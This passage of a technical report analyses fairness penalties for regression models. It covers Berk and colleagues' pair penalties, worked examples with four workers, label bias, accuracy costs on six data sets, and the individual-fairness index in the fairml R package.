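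The hybrid f₃ is zero when, for each label, the two groups have the same average prediction. This is a version of equality of opportunity based only on averages, so differences can still cancel within a label. If two high earners in group 1 had predictions of 1 and 5, and two in group 2 both had 3, the "high" half of f₃ would be zero even though the predictions in all four cross-group pairs differ by 2. f₁ would count all four differences.

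### Adding the penalty to training

Berk and colleagues designed these penalties to shape a model during training as well as to measure it afterwards. In a linear model, a prediction is a weighted sum of a person's features, w · x, where x is the list of features and w the list of coefficients. The computer looks for the coefficients that minimize

mean squared error + λ · f₁ + γ · ‖w‖.

The number λ sets how heavily unfairness is penalized. When λ = 0, the fairness penalty drops out, leaving only the accuracy term and the last term, a standard guard against overfitting that keeps the coefficients small. To enforce group fairness instead of individual fairness, the analyst replaces f₁ with f₂.

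The search is easy because the whole expression is convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of w. The difference between two predictions is w · (xᵢ − xⱼ), and its square is convex in w. The outcome weights are fixed because the recorded outcomes don't change during training, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex. A computer can therefore find the best coefficients without getting stuck at a point that is only better than the points near it. This isn't generally true of a neural network, because its predictions aren't linear in its coefficients.

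When the outcome is yes or no, the model is a logistic regression, which turns w · x into a probability. To stay convex, the penalty compares the values of w · x, known as log-odds, rather than the probabilities. Probabilities of 1% and 2% differ by 0.70 in log-odds, while 50% and 60% differ by only 0.41. After squaring, the penalty for the first difference is three times as large, although a loan applicant might care far more about the second.

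Berk and colleagues allow two ways of using the sensitive attribute. In the "single model" setting, the model leaves out the attribute and applies the same coefficients to everyone, so only the penalty uses group membership. In the "separate models" setting, each group has its own coefficients. P and Q could arise only in the second setting, because a single model based on qualification would have to treat Ana and Cal alike. With more features, a single model can still disadvantage a group through features that encode membership, and the penalty discourages it from relying on them.

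The four workers also illustrate an unwanted effect of the penalty. Suppose the rule is 2 + k · (qualification score − 2), so that k = 1 gives model R. Its mean squared error is (1 − k)², and f₁ is 0.0366k². Without the overfitting term, the best value is

k = 1 / (1 + 0.0366λ).

At λ = 10, k is 0.73, and the predictions move from 1 and 3 to 1.27 and 2.73. At λ = 100, they are 1.79 and 2.21. This rule treats the matched pairs identically for any k, so the penalty had no unfairness between them to correct. The predictions move closer together only because pairs of people with different outcomes still have a little weight in the penalty.

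### Spread within the groups

What f₁ measures becomes clearer if every pair has a weight of 1. Let m₁ and m₂ be the groups' average predictions. Each prediction is its group's average plus a deviation, uᵢ in group 1 and vⱼ in group 2, so

ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ = (m₁ − m₂) + uᵢ − vⱼ.

Squaring this gives three squares and three products. The deviations in each group average zero, so all three products disappear when we average over the cross pairs. What remains is

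f₁ = (m₁ − m₂)² + V₁ + V₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the predictions within each group, meaning the average squared deviations.

| Model | Squared gap in averages | Variance in group 1 | Variance in group 2 | f₁ with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the first part compares the groups. The rest penalizes spread in the predictions, and it makes up all of R's score, even though R's predictions vary only because the workers' wages vary.

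Measures of inequality can be split in a similar way. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) divides an index of how unequally people benefit from a model into a part between groups and a part within them. It warns that reducing only the part between groups can increase the part within them. Similarly, if we exchange Ben's and Dee's predictions in model P, the squared gap falls from 1 to 0, but the two variances together rise from 2 to 2.5. The analogy is limited because a variance of predictions includes differences that people deserve.

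Weights that fall as outcomes differ more remove most of this penalty, but not all of it. With the weights for yes/no outcomes, the same split between variance within groups and the gap between group means applies separately to the people with each label. Suppose that among borrowers who repaid, half of each group had a score of 1 and half had a score of 3. The two groups' scores have identical distributions, so equality of opportunity holds for these borrowers, but the average squared difference over pairs from different groups is still 2, all of it from variance.

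This is defensible if the outcome is the full measure of merit, because everyone in the example repaid and half the cross pairs still got different scores. But a lender has to predict before knowing who will repay. If one borrower had a secure job and another a precarious one, different scores could have been reasonable even though both eventually repaid. f₁ counts two people as equals when their outcomes match, even if the match is due to luck.

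Do and colleagues find the same split within their outcome bands and give a mathematical reason for keeping the variance. In models where the prediction is a curved function of w · x, such as those for yes/no outcomes or counts, equal averages of w · x don't guarantee equal average predictions. Keeping the variance gives a convex penalty that also limits the gap in average predictions between people from different groups in the same outcome band.

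The lowest possible variance is zero, which a model achieves by giving everyone the same prediction. Berk and colleagues point out that any constant model scores zero on f₁, f₂ and f₃, and in their experiments the models approached the best constant as λ grew. For the four workers, that constant is 2. Its mean squared error is 1, compared with 0.5 for P and Q, and it predicts the same value for Ben and Dee as for the others, despite their higher qualifications. The penalty doesn't count this as unfair, because it has no term that requires different people to get different predictions.

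### Accuracy under another name?

One could argue that f₁ measures accuracy rather than fairness. If a model's predictions are close to the recorded outcomes, people with similar outcomes must get similar predictions. For two people with the same outcome, the difference between their predictions can't exceed the sum of their absolute errors. Berk and colleagues concede that a perfect model has a low penalty and that one might therefore see their penalties as "an unusual proxy for standard accuracy".

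They reply that the models that matter in practice are imperfect ones of similar accuracy, and that among these the penalty favours models that give similar predictions to people from different groups with similar outcomes. The four workers illustrate this. Suppose a model predicts 2 for Ana and Cal and 3 for Ben and Dee. Like P, it is one unit too high for two workers and right for the other two, so its mean squared error is also 0.5. But both of its errors are on the same matched pair, and its f₁ is 0.009, compared with 0.546 for P.

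That score is also lower than the perfect model's 0.037, because the predictions are closer together. Adding 10 to every prediction would make an accurate model inaccurate without changing f₁. So the penalty does not measure accuracy. The sceptic is right, though, that the penalty and accuracy depend on the same record, so an error in that record affects both.

### When the record is wrong

In the earlier case, Cal has a qualification score of 3 but a recorded wage of 1, and we now assume that the employer's discrimination is the reason. Model R copies the recorded wage. Another model, U, predicts each worker's qualification score, so it gives Cal 3. We can calculate f₁ for both models with the usual outcome weights, and again with weights that apply the same formula to differences in qualification.

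| Model | Prediction for Cal | f₁, similarity by outcome | f₁, similarity by qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (copies recorded wages) | 1 | 0.037 | 1.018 |
| U (follows qualifications) | 3 | 1.018 | 0.037 |

The two scores swap exactly, because R gives Cal the same prediction as Ana, who matches Cal by outcome, while U gives Cal the same prediction as Ben, who matches Cal by qualification. With outcome weights, U scores even worse than P. Using these weights in training would reinforce the discrimination, because the accuracy and fairness terms would both pull Cal's prediction towards 1.

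Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that predicts every recorded label exactly always satisfies it. They count 13 of 20 measures in a 2018 survey as bias preserving, including equality of opportunity. The condition of Dwork and colleagues is not, because it uses a separate metric for similarity. The penalty f₁ is bias preserving with weights for yes/no outcomes, since a model that predicts every label exactly scores zero, and very nearly so with exponential weights.

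Wachter and colleagues conclude that somebody should decide whether the bias in the labels is acceptable before using a bias-preserving measure, not that such measures are always wrong. They also argue that, under European Union law, a developer who uses one where discrimination is already established may give claimants initial evidence of discrimination, and would then have to justify the disparity.

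In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) show how readily a model can learn bias from the scores it is trained on. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the truth and made biased copies by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points. They then trained linear models on the text of the applications, leaving out the gender field. To test the models, they rewrote each application to present the applicant as a man and as a woman, and compared the two predictions.

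The text revealed gender almost perfectly, so the models could reproduce nearly all of the added bias. At the highest level of bias, Isley and colleagues' formula gives the male version of an application an advantage of about 3.9 points, and their measurements broadly follow it. They didn't test the pair penalty, but their set-up shows the problem with it. Apart from random noise, a woman's true score is 5 points higher than that of a man with the same biased score. With outcome weights, the penalty would treat the two as equals and push their predictions together.

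Real records can have the same fault. Isley and colleagues cite the use of future health spending to stand in for medical need, which works against Black patients because equally sick white patients spend more on average. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of crime data, which are biased against Black Americans because police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods. Black and white patients with equal spending are therefore not equally ill on average, and two people with equal arrest records have not necessarily behaved alike.

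For this reason, Lahoti and colleagues object to using training labels to measure similarity. They argue that fairness requirements are there to address injustices that the data don't capture, so taking similarity from the same data defeats the purpose. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a stricter alternative that also uses outcomes: a model must never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one, judged by their true outcomes rather than the recorded ones. This would protect Cal, and unlike f₁ it takes account of direction. But nobody observes the true outcome directly, and applying the definition seems to require strong assumptions about how that outcome depends on people's features.

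Measuring similarity by features is technically simple. Zhao and Ng use weights with the same exponential shape, based on the distance between two people's features instead of their outcomes. But this brings back the problem of choosing a metric, and features can be biased too. Lahoti and colleagues give the example of the SAT, an American university admissions test. Applicants can take it several times and report only their best score, but each attempt costs money. A poorer applicant with a slightly lower score may therefore be just as able as a richer one, but weights based on scores would treat the two as different.

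The data also don't show which kind of similarity to trust. Cal's qualification of 3 and wage of 1 could mean that the employer discriminated against Cal, which would make the wage misleading, or that Cal lacked an important skill that nobody recorded, which would make the qualification score misleading. Deciding between these explanations takes evidence from outside the data set, such as how the employer set wages.

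### Pairs within a group

In the same example, Cal and Dee both have a qualification score of 3, but R predicts 1 for Cal and 3 for Dee. Both are in group 2, so no version of f₁ compares them directly, whether its weights use outcomes or qualifications. The pair violates the Lipschitz condition because their predictions differ despite their equal qualifications.

The penalty does limit differences within a group indirectly, since two people in group 1 with very different predictions can't both have predictions close to that of the same person in group 2. But this works only if group 2 has somebody similar to them. Suppose two executives joined group 1, each with a recorded wage of 9, and a model predicted 5 for one and 13 for the other. Nobody in group 2 earned more than 3, so if we keep the original units, every cross pair that includes an executive has a weight of practically zero. However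 far apart the executives' predictions were, they would add almost nothing to the penalty. Adding the executives would even halve P's penalty, from 0.546 to 0.273, because the average would be over eight cross pairs instead of four.

Correcting a model's treatment of groups can also create new grievances within them. Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-group fairness*, give the example of two women applying to a college. A model trained only for accuracy would admit the second and reject the first, but a model trained to treat men and women equally might do the reverse. The second woman could then fairly complain, because equality between the sexes did not require her to lose her place to another woman.

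To prevent this, Kim and colleagues compare the fair model with the unconstrained one and count how often the two rank a pair from the same group in the same order. Adding a term for this agreement to training improved consistency within groups without reducing accuracy or fairness between groups. The check only compares order, so both P and Q would pass, because they rank the workers within each group as R does. It also assumes that the historical record contains no bias within a group. If the employer underpaid Cal but not Dee, the unconstrained model would rank Cal below an equally qualified colleague, and the fair model would score better on the check for keeping that ranking.

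## What the pair penalty costs in accuracy on six data sets

Adding a fairness penalty to training moves a model away from its most accurate fit. In 2017, Berk and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. They tested the individual penalty f₁ and the group penalty f₂ on six data sets, and the hybrid penalty f₃ on the four with yes/no outcomes.

| Data set | Outcome | Records | Sensitive attribute | Size of smaller group | Regression |
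|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 (US census, 1994) | 32,561 | Gender | 10,771 | Logistic |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate of a US community | 1,994 | Race | 227 | Linear |
| COMPAS | Violent reoffending within two years (Florida) | 3,373 | Race | 1,455 | Logistic |
| Default | Failure to pay a credit card bill (Taiwan) | 30,000 | Gender | 11,888 | Logistic |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 27,478 | Gender | 12,079 | Logistic |
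| Sentencing | Length of prison sentence | 5,969 | Gender | 385 | Linear |

Of the six data sets, only Sentencing and Communities and Crime have numerical outcomes. Each record in Communities and Crime describes a whole community, so "individual" fairness there means giving similar predictions to communities with similar crime rates.

### Tracing the frontier

For each data set and penalty, Berk and colleagues fitted a model with λ = 0, recorded its error and penalty, and then refitted it with increasing values of λ. Plotting the results gives the *accuracy-fairness frontier*, a curve of the lowest error they could reach at each level of unfairness. For the logistic models, the error was the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the recorded 0 or 1.

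The experiments used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. Cross-validation was also used to choose γ, the strength of the regularization that limits overfitting, separately for each λ. For the three largest data sets, the procedure was run on random samples of 30–50% of the records and repeated with three different samples.

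Berk and colleagues also calculated the penalties from a random sample of cross pairs, with twice as many pairs as there were people in the smaller group. This meant 770 of about 2.1 million pairs for Sentencing, and 454 of about 400,000 for Communities and Crime. They reported that adding more pairs didn't substantially improve the curves and made their software unstable when they applied individual fairness to yes/no outcomes.

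In linear regression, λ is the rate at which the mean squared error rises as the penalty falls along the frontier, at least on the training data and without the overfitting term. At λ = 2, lowering the penalty by another 0.01 raises the error by about 0.02. The first small improvement in fairness barely raises the error, because λ starts at zero. Each further improvement of the same size raises it by at least as much as the one before, because the error and the penalty are both convex. Data sets differ in how quickly the error rises.

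### The price of fairness

The penalties have different scales in different data sets, which makes the frontiers hard to compare. Berk and colleagues therefore define the *price of fairness*:

PoF(α) = (lowest error of any model with f ≤ α · f\*) / (error of the unconstrained model),

where f is the chosen penalty and f\* is its value for the unconstrained model. The fraction α runs from 1, which requires no improvement, down to 0, which requires the penalty to vanish. A price of 1 means that fairness costs nothing, and a price of 1.2 means that it raises the error by 20%.

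Here is an example with invented numbers. Two employers have the same recorded wages and the same groups, but different information about their workers.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Error of unconstrained model | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Penalty of unconstrained model | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Highest penalty allowed at α = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Lowest error within that limit | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Price of fairness at α = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

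Halving the penalty reduces accuracy equally for both employers, but A's improved model still has 7.5 times the penalty of B's original one. Because α is relative, it doesn't show how unfair the starting model was. A regulator who required α = 0.5 of both employers would therefore hold B to a stricter limit on the penalty, even though B's model was fairer to begin with.

The price of fairness also depends on how well the unconstrained model predicts. If the wages have a variance of 1, predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1 and a penalty of zero. With an unconstrained error of 0.40, the price of fairness for either employer therefore cannot exceed 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. If the unconstrained error were 0.90, the limit would be 1.11. So a low price of fairness can mean that fairness and accuracy hardly conflict, or that the unconstrained model predicted poorly.

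### What the six data sets showed

On Adult, Communities and Crime, Law School and Sentencing, the error rose at a roughly steady rate as the individual penalty fell. On COMPAS and Default, the penalty could fall a long way with almost no increase in error, but below a small threshold the error rose steeply. Berk and colleagues mention that linear models tend to predict poorly on Default, which may partly explain why the early reductions in the penalty there raised the error so little.

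Individual fairness reduced accuracy more than group fairness did all along the frontier on four of the data sets. The exceptions were again COMPAS and Default, where group fairness could reduce accuracy more when the models had to meet a strict fairness limit.

The price of fairness also varied by data set. It stayed low on COMPAS and Sentencing but rose steadily on Communities and Crime and on Law School. On Default, the price of group and hybrid fairness rose substantially as α fell, while the price of individual fairness changed much less.

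Giving each group its own coefficients barely improved the frontier between accuracy and fairness, and sometimes made it worse. The price of fairness did differ on two data sets. Group fairness on Law School reduced accuracy considerably more with a single model than with separate ones, while individual fairness on Adult reduced it considerably less. Berk and colleagues suggest that the debate over whether models should use attributes such as race and gender may matter less than people expect, at least for linear and logistic models on data like these.

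### Why group fairness sometimes cost more

These results seem to contradict the mathematics. For any model, f₂ is never larger than f₁, so group fairness should never reduce accuracy more than individual fairness at the same limit. Separate models should also never do worse than a single model, because their two sets of coefficients can be equal.

Both guarantees hold only on the data used for fitting, and Berk and colleagues attribute the reversals to overfitting. The form of the group penalty helps to explain this. In a single linear model,

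f₂ = (w · c)²,

where w is the list of coefficients and c is the weighted average difference in features over the cross pairs. To bring f₂ to zero, the coefficients have to satisfy just one equation, w · c = 0. A model with 128 features can do that and still have 127 ways to adjust itself to accidents in the training data. The value of c is also slightly different for new people, so advantages that cancelled in training may no longer cancel. The individual penalty leaves less freedom, because it charges for every difference between the two predictions in a pair and so tends to shrink the coefficients.

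Separate models have twice as many coefficients to fit. On Communities and Crime, the smaller group's model would have to fit 128 coefficients to only 227 records. For both group fairness and separate models, cross-validation tended to select a larger γ to control overfitting, which reduced accuracy.

Group fairness can have a higher price of fairness than individual fairness even without overfitting, because each penalty's limit is a fraction α of its own value in the unconstrained model. In the four-worker example, model P has an f₁ of 0.546 and an f₂ of 0.259. If P were the unconstrained model, α = 0.5 would limit f₁ to 0.273 and f₂ to 0.130. Because these limits differ, the guarantee no longer applies.

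### How far the results reach

The evidence is weakest for the two data sets with numerical outcomes. They have the smallest minorities, so each test part contained only about 23 communities or 39 prisoners from the minority. Berk and colleagues also ran the cross-validation only once on each data set. The sampling of pairs is easier to fix. Do and colleagues point out that in a linear model the whole penalty reduces to a table with one row and one column per feature, which a computer needs to calculate only once. For their own related penalty, this took seven seconds on 45,222 records.

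Berk and colleagues used only linear and logistic models, and say they wanted to study the trade-off rather than find the most accurate model. A more flexible model could lose more accuracy under the penalty because it has more to lose, or less because it makes fewer errors for the penalty to correct. A perfect model would have an f₁ close to zero, so the conflict comes mostly from imperfect prediction. Statistical parity, however, can force errors that better prediction can't remove. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves that if two groups' average outcomes differ by Δ, the mean squared errors of the two groups must add up to at least Δ²/2 under statistical parity.

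The experiment also compared only two groups at a time and traded accuracy against one penalty at a time. The curves therefore don't show how much training for individual fairness also improves group fairness. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe how to explore this by training with both penalties, each with its own λ.

Some of the data are also open to dispute. Communities and Crime combines a 1990 survey of police departments with FBI crime reports from 1995, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Berk and colleagues put 227 communities in the smaller group, which they describe as communities where black residents outnumber every other racial group. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) divides the same communities by percentage of black residents and gets groups of 970 and 1,024. The COMPAS outcome is an arrest for a violent crime, and *On the Validity of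 Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) questions whether arrests are a sound measure of offending. In Sentencing, the outcome is a judge's decision, so any leniency towards one sex would affect which prisoners the penalty treats as similar.

### Later tests

Two later studies compare ordinary linear regression with a version that includes a penalty from Berk and colleagues. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* doesn't specify which of the penalties it used. In *FairReweighing*, Xi and Yu (2025) describe theirs as the penalty for individual fairness.

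| Study | Data set and outcome | Error without penalty | Error with penalty | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* | Communities and Crime, crime rate | 0.033 | 0.037 | 12% |
| | Law School, grades | 0.107 | 0.121 | 13% |
| | Survey of Youth, grades | 0.153 | 0.189 | 24% |
| | Portuguese pupils, final grade | 4.77 | 5.28 | 11% |
| | University students, first-semester grades | 2.24 | 2.43 | 8% |
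| Xi and Yu | Communities and Crime, crime rate | 0.020 | 0.024 | 20% |
| | Law School, first-year grades | 0.073 | 0.075 | 3% |

We can't work out from these increases how much error a given gain in fairness adds, because neither study reports how far the penalty fell. The increases in the 2020 study also reflect how the experimenters chose their settings. They shortlisted settings whose error was within about 10% of the best and took the one with the smallest gap between groups, so one would expect an increase of around 10%.

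Both studies found that the penalty improved group fairness. On Communities and Crime, the largest gap between the two groups in the share of predictions below any cut-off fell from 0.55 to 0.16 in the 2020 study. Xi and Yu used a ratio that equals 1 under separation, the general condition that Scutari and colleagues call equality of opportunity, and it fell from 1.58 to 1.13. Their own method, which gives some training records more weight than others, reached 1.10 with the same error of 0.024. It may therefore be a better option than the pair penalty for an analyst who wants separation, though Xi and Yu point out that the penalty was not designed for that.

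Do and colleagues tested f₁ and f₂ on nine data sets, some with up to five groups, and plotted error against the gap in predictive performance between groups. Most of the fairness methods they compared, including their own, offered a wide range of trade-offs between error and the gap. Their penalty was generally among the best, reducing the gap substantially while maintaining accuracy.

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) finds, for both two and three groups, that slightly relaxing statistical parity recovers most of the accuracy lost by enforcing it strictly. This resembles the steep rise near zero that Berk and colleagues saw on COMPAS and Default, although the fairness criterion is different.

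The closest evidence for more flexible models comes from Zhao and Ng, who trained neural networks to predict salaries and medical charges. Their pair penalty, which matches people by features, could make predictions very consistent, but it often reduced accuracy more than their penalty based on the average of similar people.

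## The index from 0 to 1 in the fairml software

The size of the pair penalty depends on the data set, so a penalty of 0.3 means little by itself. The fairml package for R, a statistical programming language, instead measures individual fairness on a fixed scale from 0 for a completely fair model to 1 for the unconstrained model. Scutari (2023) built the package around *fair ridge regression*, a method that Scutari and colleagues had proposed earlier. The index uses that method's coefficients, so it makes little sense without the method.

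### Fair ridge regression, step by step

The method uses the outcomes y, the sensitive attributes S, and the predictors X, which are the other facts about each person. It first regresses each predictor on S by ordinary least squares, which minimizes squared errors, and keeps only the part U that S doesn't explain. When S is a single attribute with two groups, this means subtracting from each person's value the average for that person's group.

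Suppose Cal's qualification score and wage were both 3 and Dee's were both 5, while Ana and Ben kept their original 1 and 3. The scores then average 2 in group 1 and 4 in group 2, so U is −1 for Ana and Cal and 1 for Ben and Dee.

Next, the computer regresses the outcome on S and U:

ŷ = μ + Sα + Uβ,

where μ is a base amount, α holds the coefficients of the sensitive attributes and β those of the stripped predictors. (This α has nothing to do with the fraction α in the price of fairness.) If S is 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 2, the most accurate fit is ŷ = 3 − S + U, which reproduces every wage.

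Finally, the method shrinks α and leaves β alone. It minimizes

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ · ‖α‖²,

where ‖α‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients of S. Statisticians call a charge of this kind a ridge penalty. At λ = 0 the model is unconstrained, and as λ grows, α approaches zero. Because U is uncorrelated with S, β keeps the same value throughout. For the four workers, α = −4 / (4 + λ), so a penalty of 4 halves it.

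| Worker | Group | Score and wage | U | Prediction, λ = 0 | Prediction, λ = 4 | Prediction, λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Cal | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Dee | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The gap between the groups' average predictions falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0. The scores alone explain the wages here, so an accurate model would not need anybody's group. The unconstrained α is still −1 because the first step moves the difference in average scores out of the predictor and into S. The step is meant to put any information the predictors carry about group averages into Sα, where the penalty can shrink it. The method can therefore handle a predictor such as an employment gap that indicates a worker's sex.

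But this treats Ben and Cal differently, although they have the same score and the same wage. The unconstrained model predicts 3 for both. As λ grows, their predictions move apart, to 4 and 2, because Ben is above the average of group 1 and Cal is below the average of group 2. The employer also has to know each applicant's group to make a prediction, even when α is zero, because U depends on the group. Scutari mentions this requirement as a reason to consider two alternative models in the package, which use S only during fitting.

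The first step has to use ordinary least squares, as the code in *R/two-stage-regression.R* does. An earlier method by Komiyama and colleagues also removed sensitive information from the predictors, but Scutari and colleagues found that its published experiments had used ridge regression for this step. Ridge regression leaves some correlation between the adjusted predictors U and the sensitive attributes S, so U still contains some of the sensitive information. In a simulation with three predictors and three sensitive attributes, the error in the fairness measure was 3–5% under strict bounds and as much as 16% under a looser one.

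### The bound on explained variance

An analyst doesn't normally choose λ directly. Because Sα and Uβ are uncorrelated, the variance of the predictions is the sum of their variances, and the analyst can set a limit r on the share due to S:

VAR(Sα) / [VAR(Sα) + VAR(Uβ)] ≤ r.

This is the package's default definition of fairness, which Scutari and colleagues describe as statistical parity. For the four workers, both variances are 1 in the unconstrained model, so the share is 0.5. Reducing the share to 0.05 requires a penalty of about 13.4, which shrinks α from −1 to −0.23.

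Scutari and colleagues say that at r = 0 the predictions are independent of S, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated with S. If group 2's scores were 1 and 7 instead of 3 and 5, its average would still be 4. With β still at 1, the model at r = 0 would predict 2 and 4 in group 1 but 0 and 6 in group 2, so full statistical parity would fail, as it did for model Q.

Scutari and colleagues compared fair ridge regression with Komiyama's method and with one by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the covariance between the predictions and each sensitive attribute separately. They used five data sets, on crime, reoffending, income, law students' grades and German credit, and repeated ten-fold cross-validation 50 times. Fair ridge regression had a lower prediction error than Komiyama's method at every bound r above zero, though the difference was negligible on crime and credit.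 At r = 0 those two methods give the same model, while Zafar's method drops so many predictors that it predicts the average for everyone.

A tight bound can still reduce accuracy a lot. Scutari predicts incomes in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth with gender, age and race as sensitive attributes. Without a constraint, these attributes account for about 45% of the variance of the predictions. With r = 0.05, the model explains 23% of the variance in incomes, and removing the constraint would nearly double that share.

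### From the pair penalty to an index

All those experiments used the bound on explained variance. The package also has a setting for individual fairness, labelled "if-berk" after Berk and colleagues. For that setting, Scutari gives the index

D = Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ| (sᵢα − sⱼα)² / Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ| (sᵢα₀ − sⱼα₀)²,

where both sums run over all pairs of people. Here sᵢ is person i's sensitive attributes, so sᵢα is the part of the prediction that comes from S, and α₀ holds the coefficients of the unconstrained model. The index is 0 if S contributes nothing to anyone's prediction. It is 1 if the coefficients of S are the same as in the unconstrained model.

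The code in *R/fgrrm.R* matches the formula for numerical outcomes. It averages over all pairs instead of summing, counts each pair in both orders, and includes each person paired with themselves, but none of this changes the ratio. The function for linear models, in *R/frrm.R* (2026), calls the same code. According to the change log on CRAN, the archive from which R users download packages, version 0.8 added individual fairness. The log lists no change to it in 0.9 or in 0.9.1, released in March 2026.

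For a bound that the analyst chooses, the software looks for a suitable ridge penalty as follows:

1. If the bound is practically zero, it removes S from the main model and stops.
2. Otherwise it fits the unconstrained model, and returns that model if its index already meets the bound.
3. If not, it tries penalties of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on until the index falls to the bound or below.
4. Between zero and that penalty, it searches for the λ that makes the gap between the index and the bound as small as possible, then refits the model there.

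The calculation takes a lot of computation and memory because the code builds full tables with one row and one column per person. For the 20,800 law students in the package's own data, one such table has about 433 million entries and takes about 3.5 gigabytes. The code recomputes the index for every penalty it tries.

### What the index no longer compares

The index takes its form from the pair penalty of Berk and colleagues, but that penalty compares whole predictions, while the index compares only the parts that come from S. When λ is very large, Ben and Cal from the table above get predictions of 4 and 2, but their S parts are both zero, so the index counts them as treated alike.

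The pair penalty f₁, with its usual outcome weights and the wages rescaled, behaves quite differently.

| Ridge penalty λ | Index D | Pair penalty f₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.136 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.159 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 0.500 |

The index falls steadily from its maximum to zero. The pair penalty falls a little at first, because Ana's prediction moves closer to Cal's and Ben's moves closer to Dee's. It then rises to more than three times its starting value as Ben's and Cal's predictions move apart. A larger data set may not behave this way, but the example shows that a low index doesn't guarantee a low pair penalty.

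The index can also miss differences that cancel within a group's average. Adding a predictor that multiplies group by qualification gives each group its own slope, as in model Q. The stripping removes the difference between that predictor's group averages but leaves the difference in slopes, and the ridge penalty doesn't apply to that difference. The two groups' average predictions under Q are equal, so the S part and the numerator in D are both zero.

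### Weights that rise with the difference in outcomes

The index also weights pairs differently. Its weight is |yᵢ − yⱼ|, which rises as the two outcomes move apart, whereas the weight in the pair penalty falls. A pair of people with the same recorded wage therefore has a weight of zero, however differently the model treats them.

To see what this does, we apply the new weight to whole predictions and average over cross pairs, using the workers' original scores and wages. A new model, V, predicts the right wages in group 1 and the exact reverse in group 2, so it gives 1 to Ana and Dee and 3 to Ben and Cal. The table shows the squared differences in predictions.

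| Cross pair | Weight | Model P | Model Q | Model R | Model V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben and Dee | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ana and Dee | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben and Cal | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Q scores the same as R, which predicts every wage exactly, because the two matched pairs on which they differ have no weight. V gets a perfect score even though both matched pairs are two units apart and Dee's qualifications count against her. On the original pair penalty, V scores 2, far worse than P's 0.546. The table isolates the effect of the weight and doesn't give the values of the index itself, which compares only the S parts.

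For categorical outcomes, the code in *R/fgrrm.R* completely reverses Berk and colleagues' rule, giving a pair a weight of 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. A defendant who reoffended is therefore compared only with defendants who did not. For survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death, the code multiplies the difference in recorded time by the difference in status. Two patients who both died have the same status, so their pair gets a weight of 0 even if one lived ten years longer.

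Scutari and colleagues don't explain why the weight should rise with the difference in outcomes. In the article that introduced the index, they say that a pair's term increases with this difference, "measured by some distance", and they choose |yᵢ − yⱼ| "for the sake of the example". The package then made that choice permanent. Its current manual, *Fair Models in Machine Learning* (Scutari, 2026), describes the setting as a penalty on pairs with different sensitive attributes and different responses, so the direction is intentional.

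Scutari comes closest to giving a reason in the 2023 article, which describes individual fairness as the accumulated difference in predictions between people in different groups, with one factor for the difference and another to identify people whose groups differ. In the code comments, the difference in outcomes is likewise the quantity to measure, and the difference in S parts is its weight. But the formula uses recorded outcomes instead of predictions, and the choice of model cannot change a recorded outcome. Even with predictions, the formula would not pick out people who are similar, which is the point of individual fairness.

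One could defend the direction by arguing that a model does most harm when it uses group membership to account for large differences in pay, though Scutari and colleagues don't make this argument. It would be a reasonable concern about groups, but it has little to do with treating similar people alike.

### A scale relative to the starting model

The index divides by the unconstrained model's sum, so every unconstrained linear model scores 1. An unconstrained model whose wage predictions for men and women differ by ten cents an hour scores the same as one whose predictions differ by ten dollars. The price of fairness has a similar weakness.

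The index is undefined if the unconstrained model has no group effect. With the workers' original scores and wages, both groups earn 2 on average, so α₀ is zero and the index is zero divided by zero. In real data α₀ will rarely be exactly zero, but it can be so small that it is mostly due to chance. The index would then be a ratio of two small, uncertain numbers.

### With one sensitive attribute, the weights cancel

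In the simplest case, the weights have no effect on the index. Scutari and colleagues don't point this out, and the derivations in the rest of this section are this report's own.

Suppose S is a single column of numbers, such as age, or a code for two groups. Then α is one number, and

(sᵢα − sⱼα)² = α² (sᵢ − sⱼ)².

The factor α² is the same for every pair, so it comes out of the sum on top of the fraction. Likewise, α₀² comes out of the sum underneath. What remains is the same on both sides,

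D = [α² · Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ| (sᵢ − sⱼ)²] / [α₀² · Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ| (sᵢ − sⱼ)²] = (α / α₀)².

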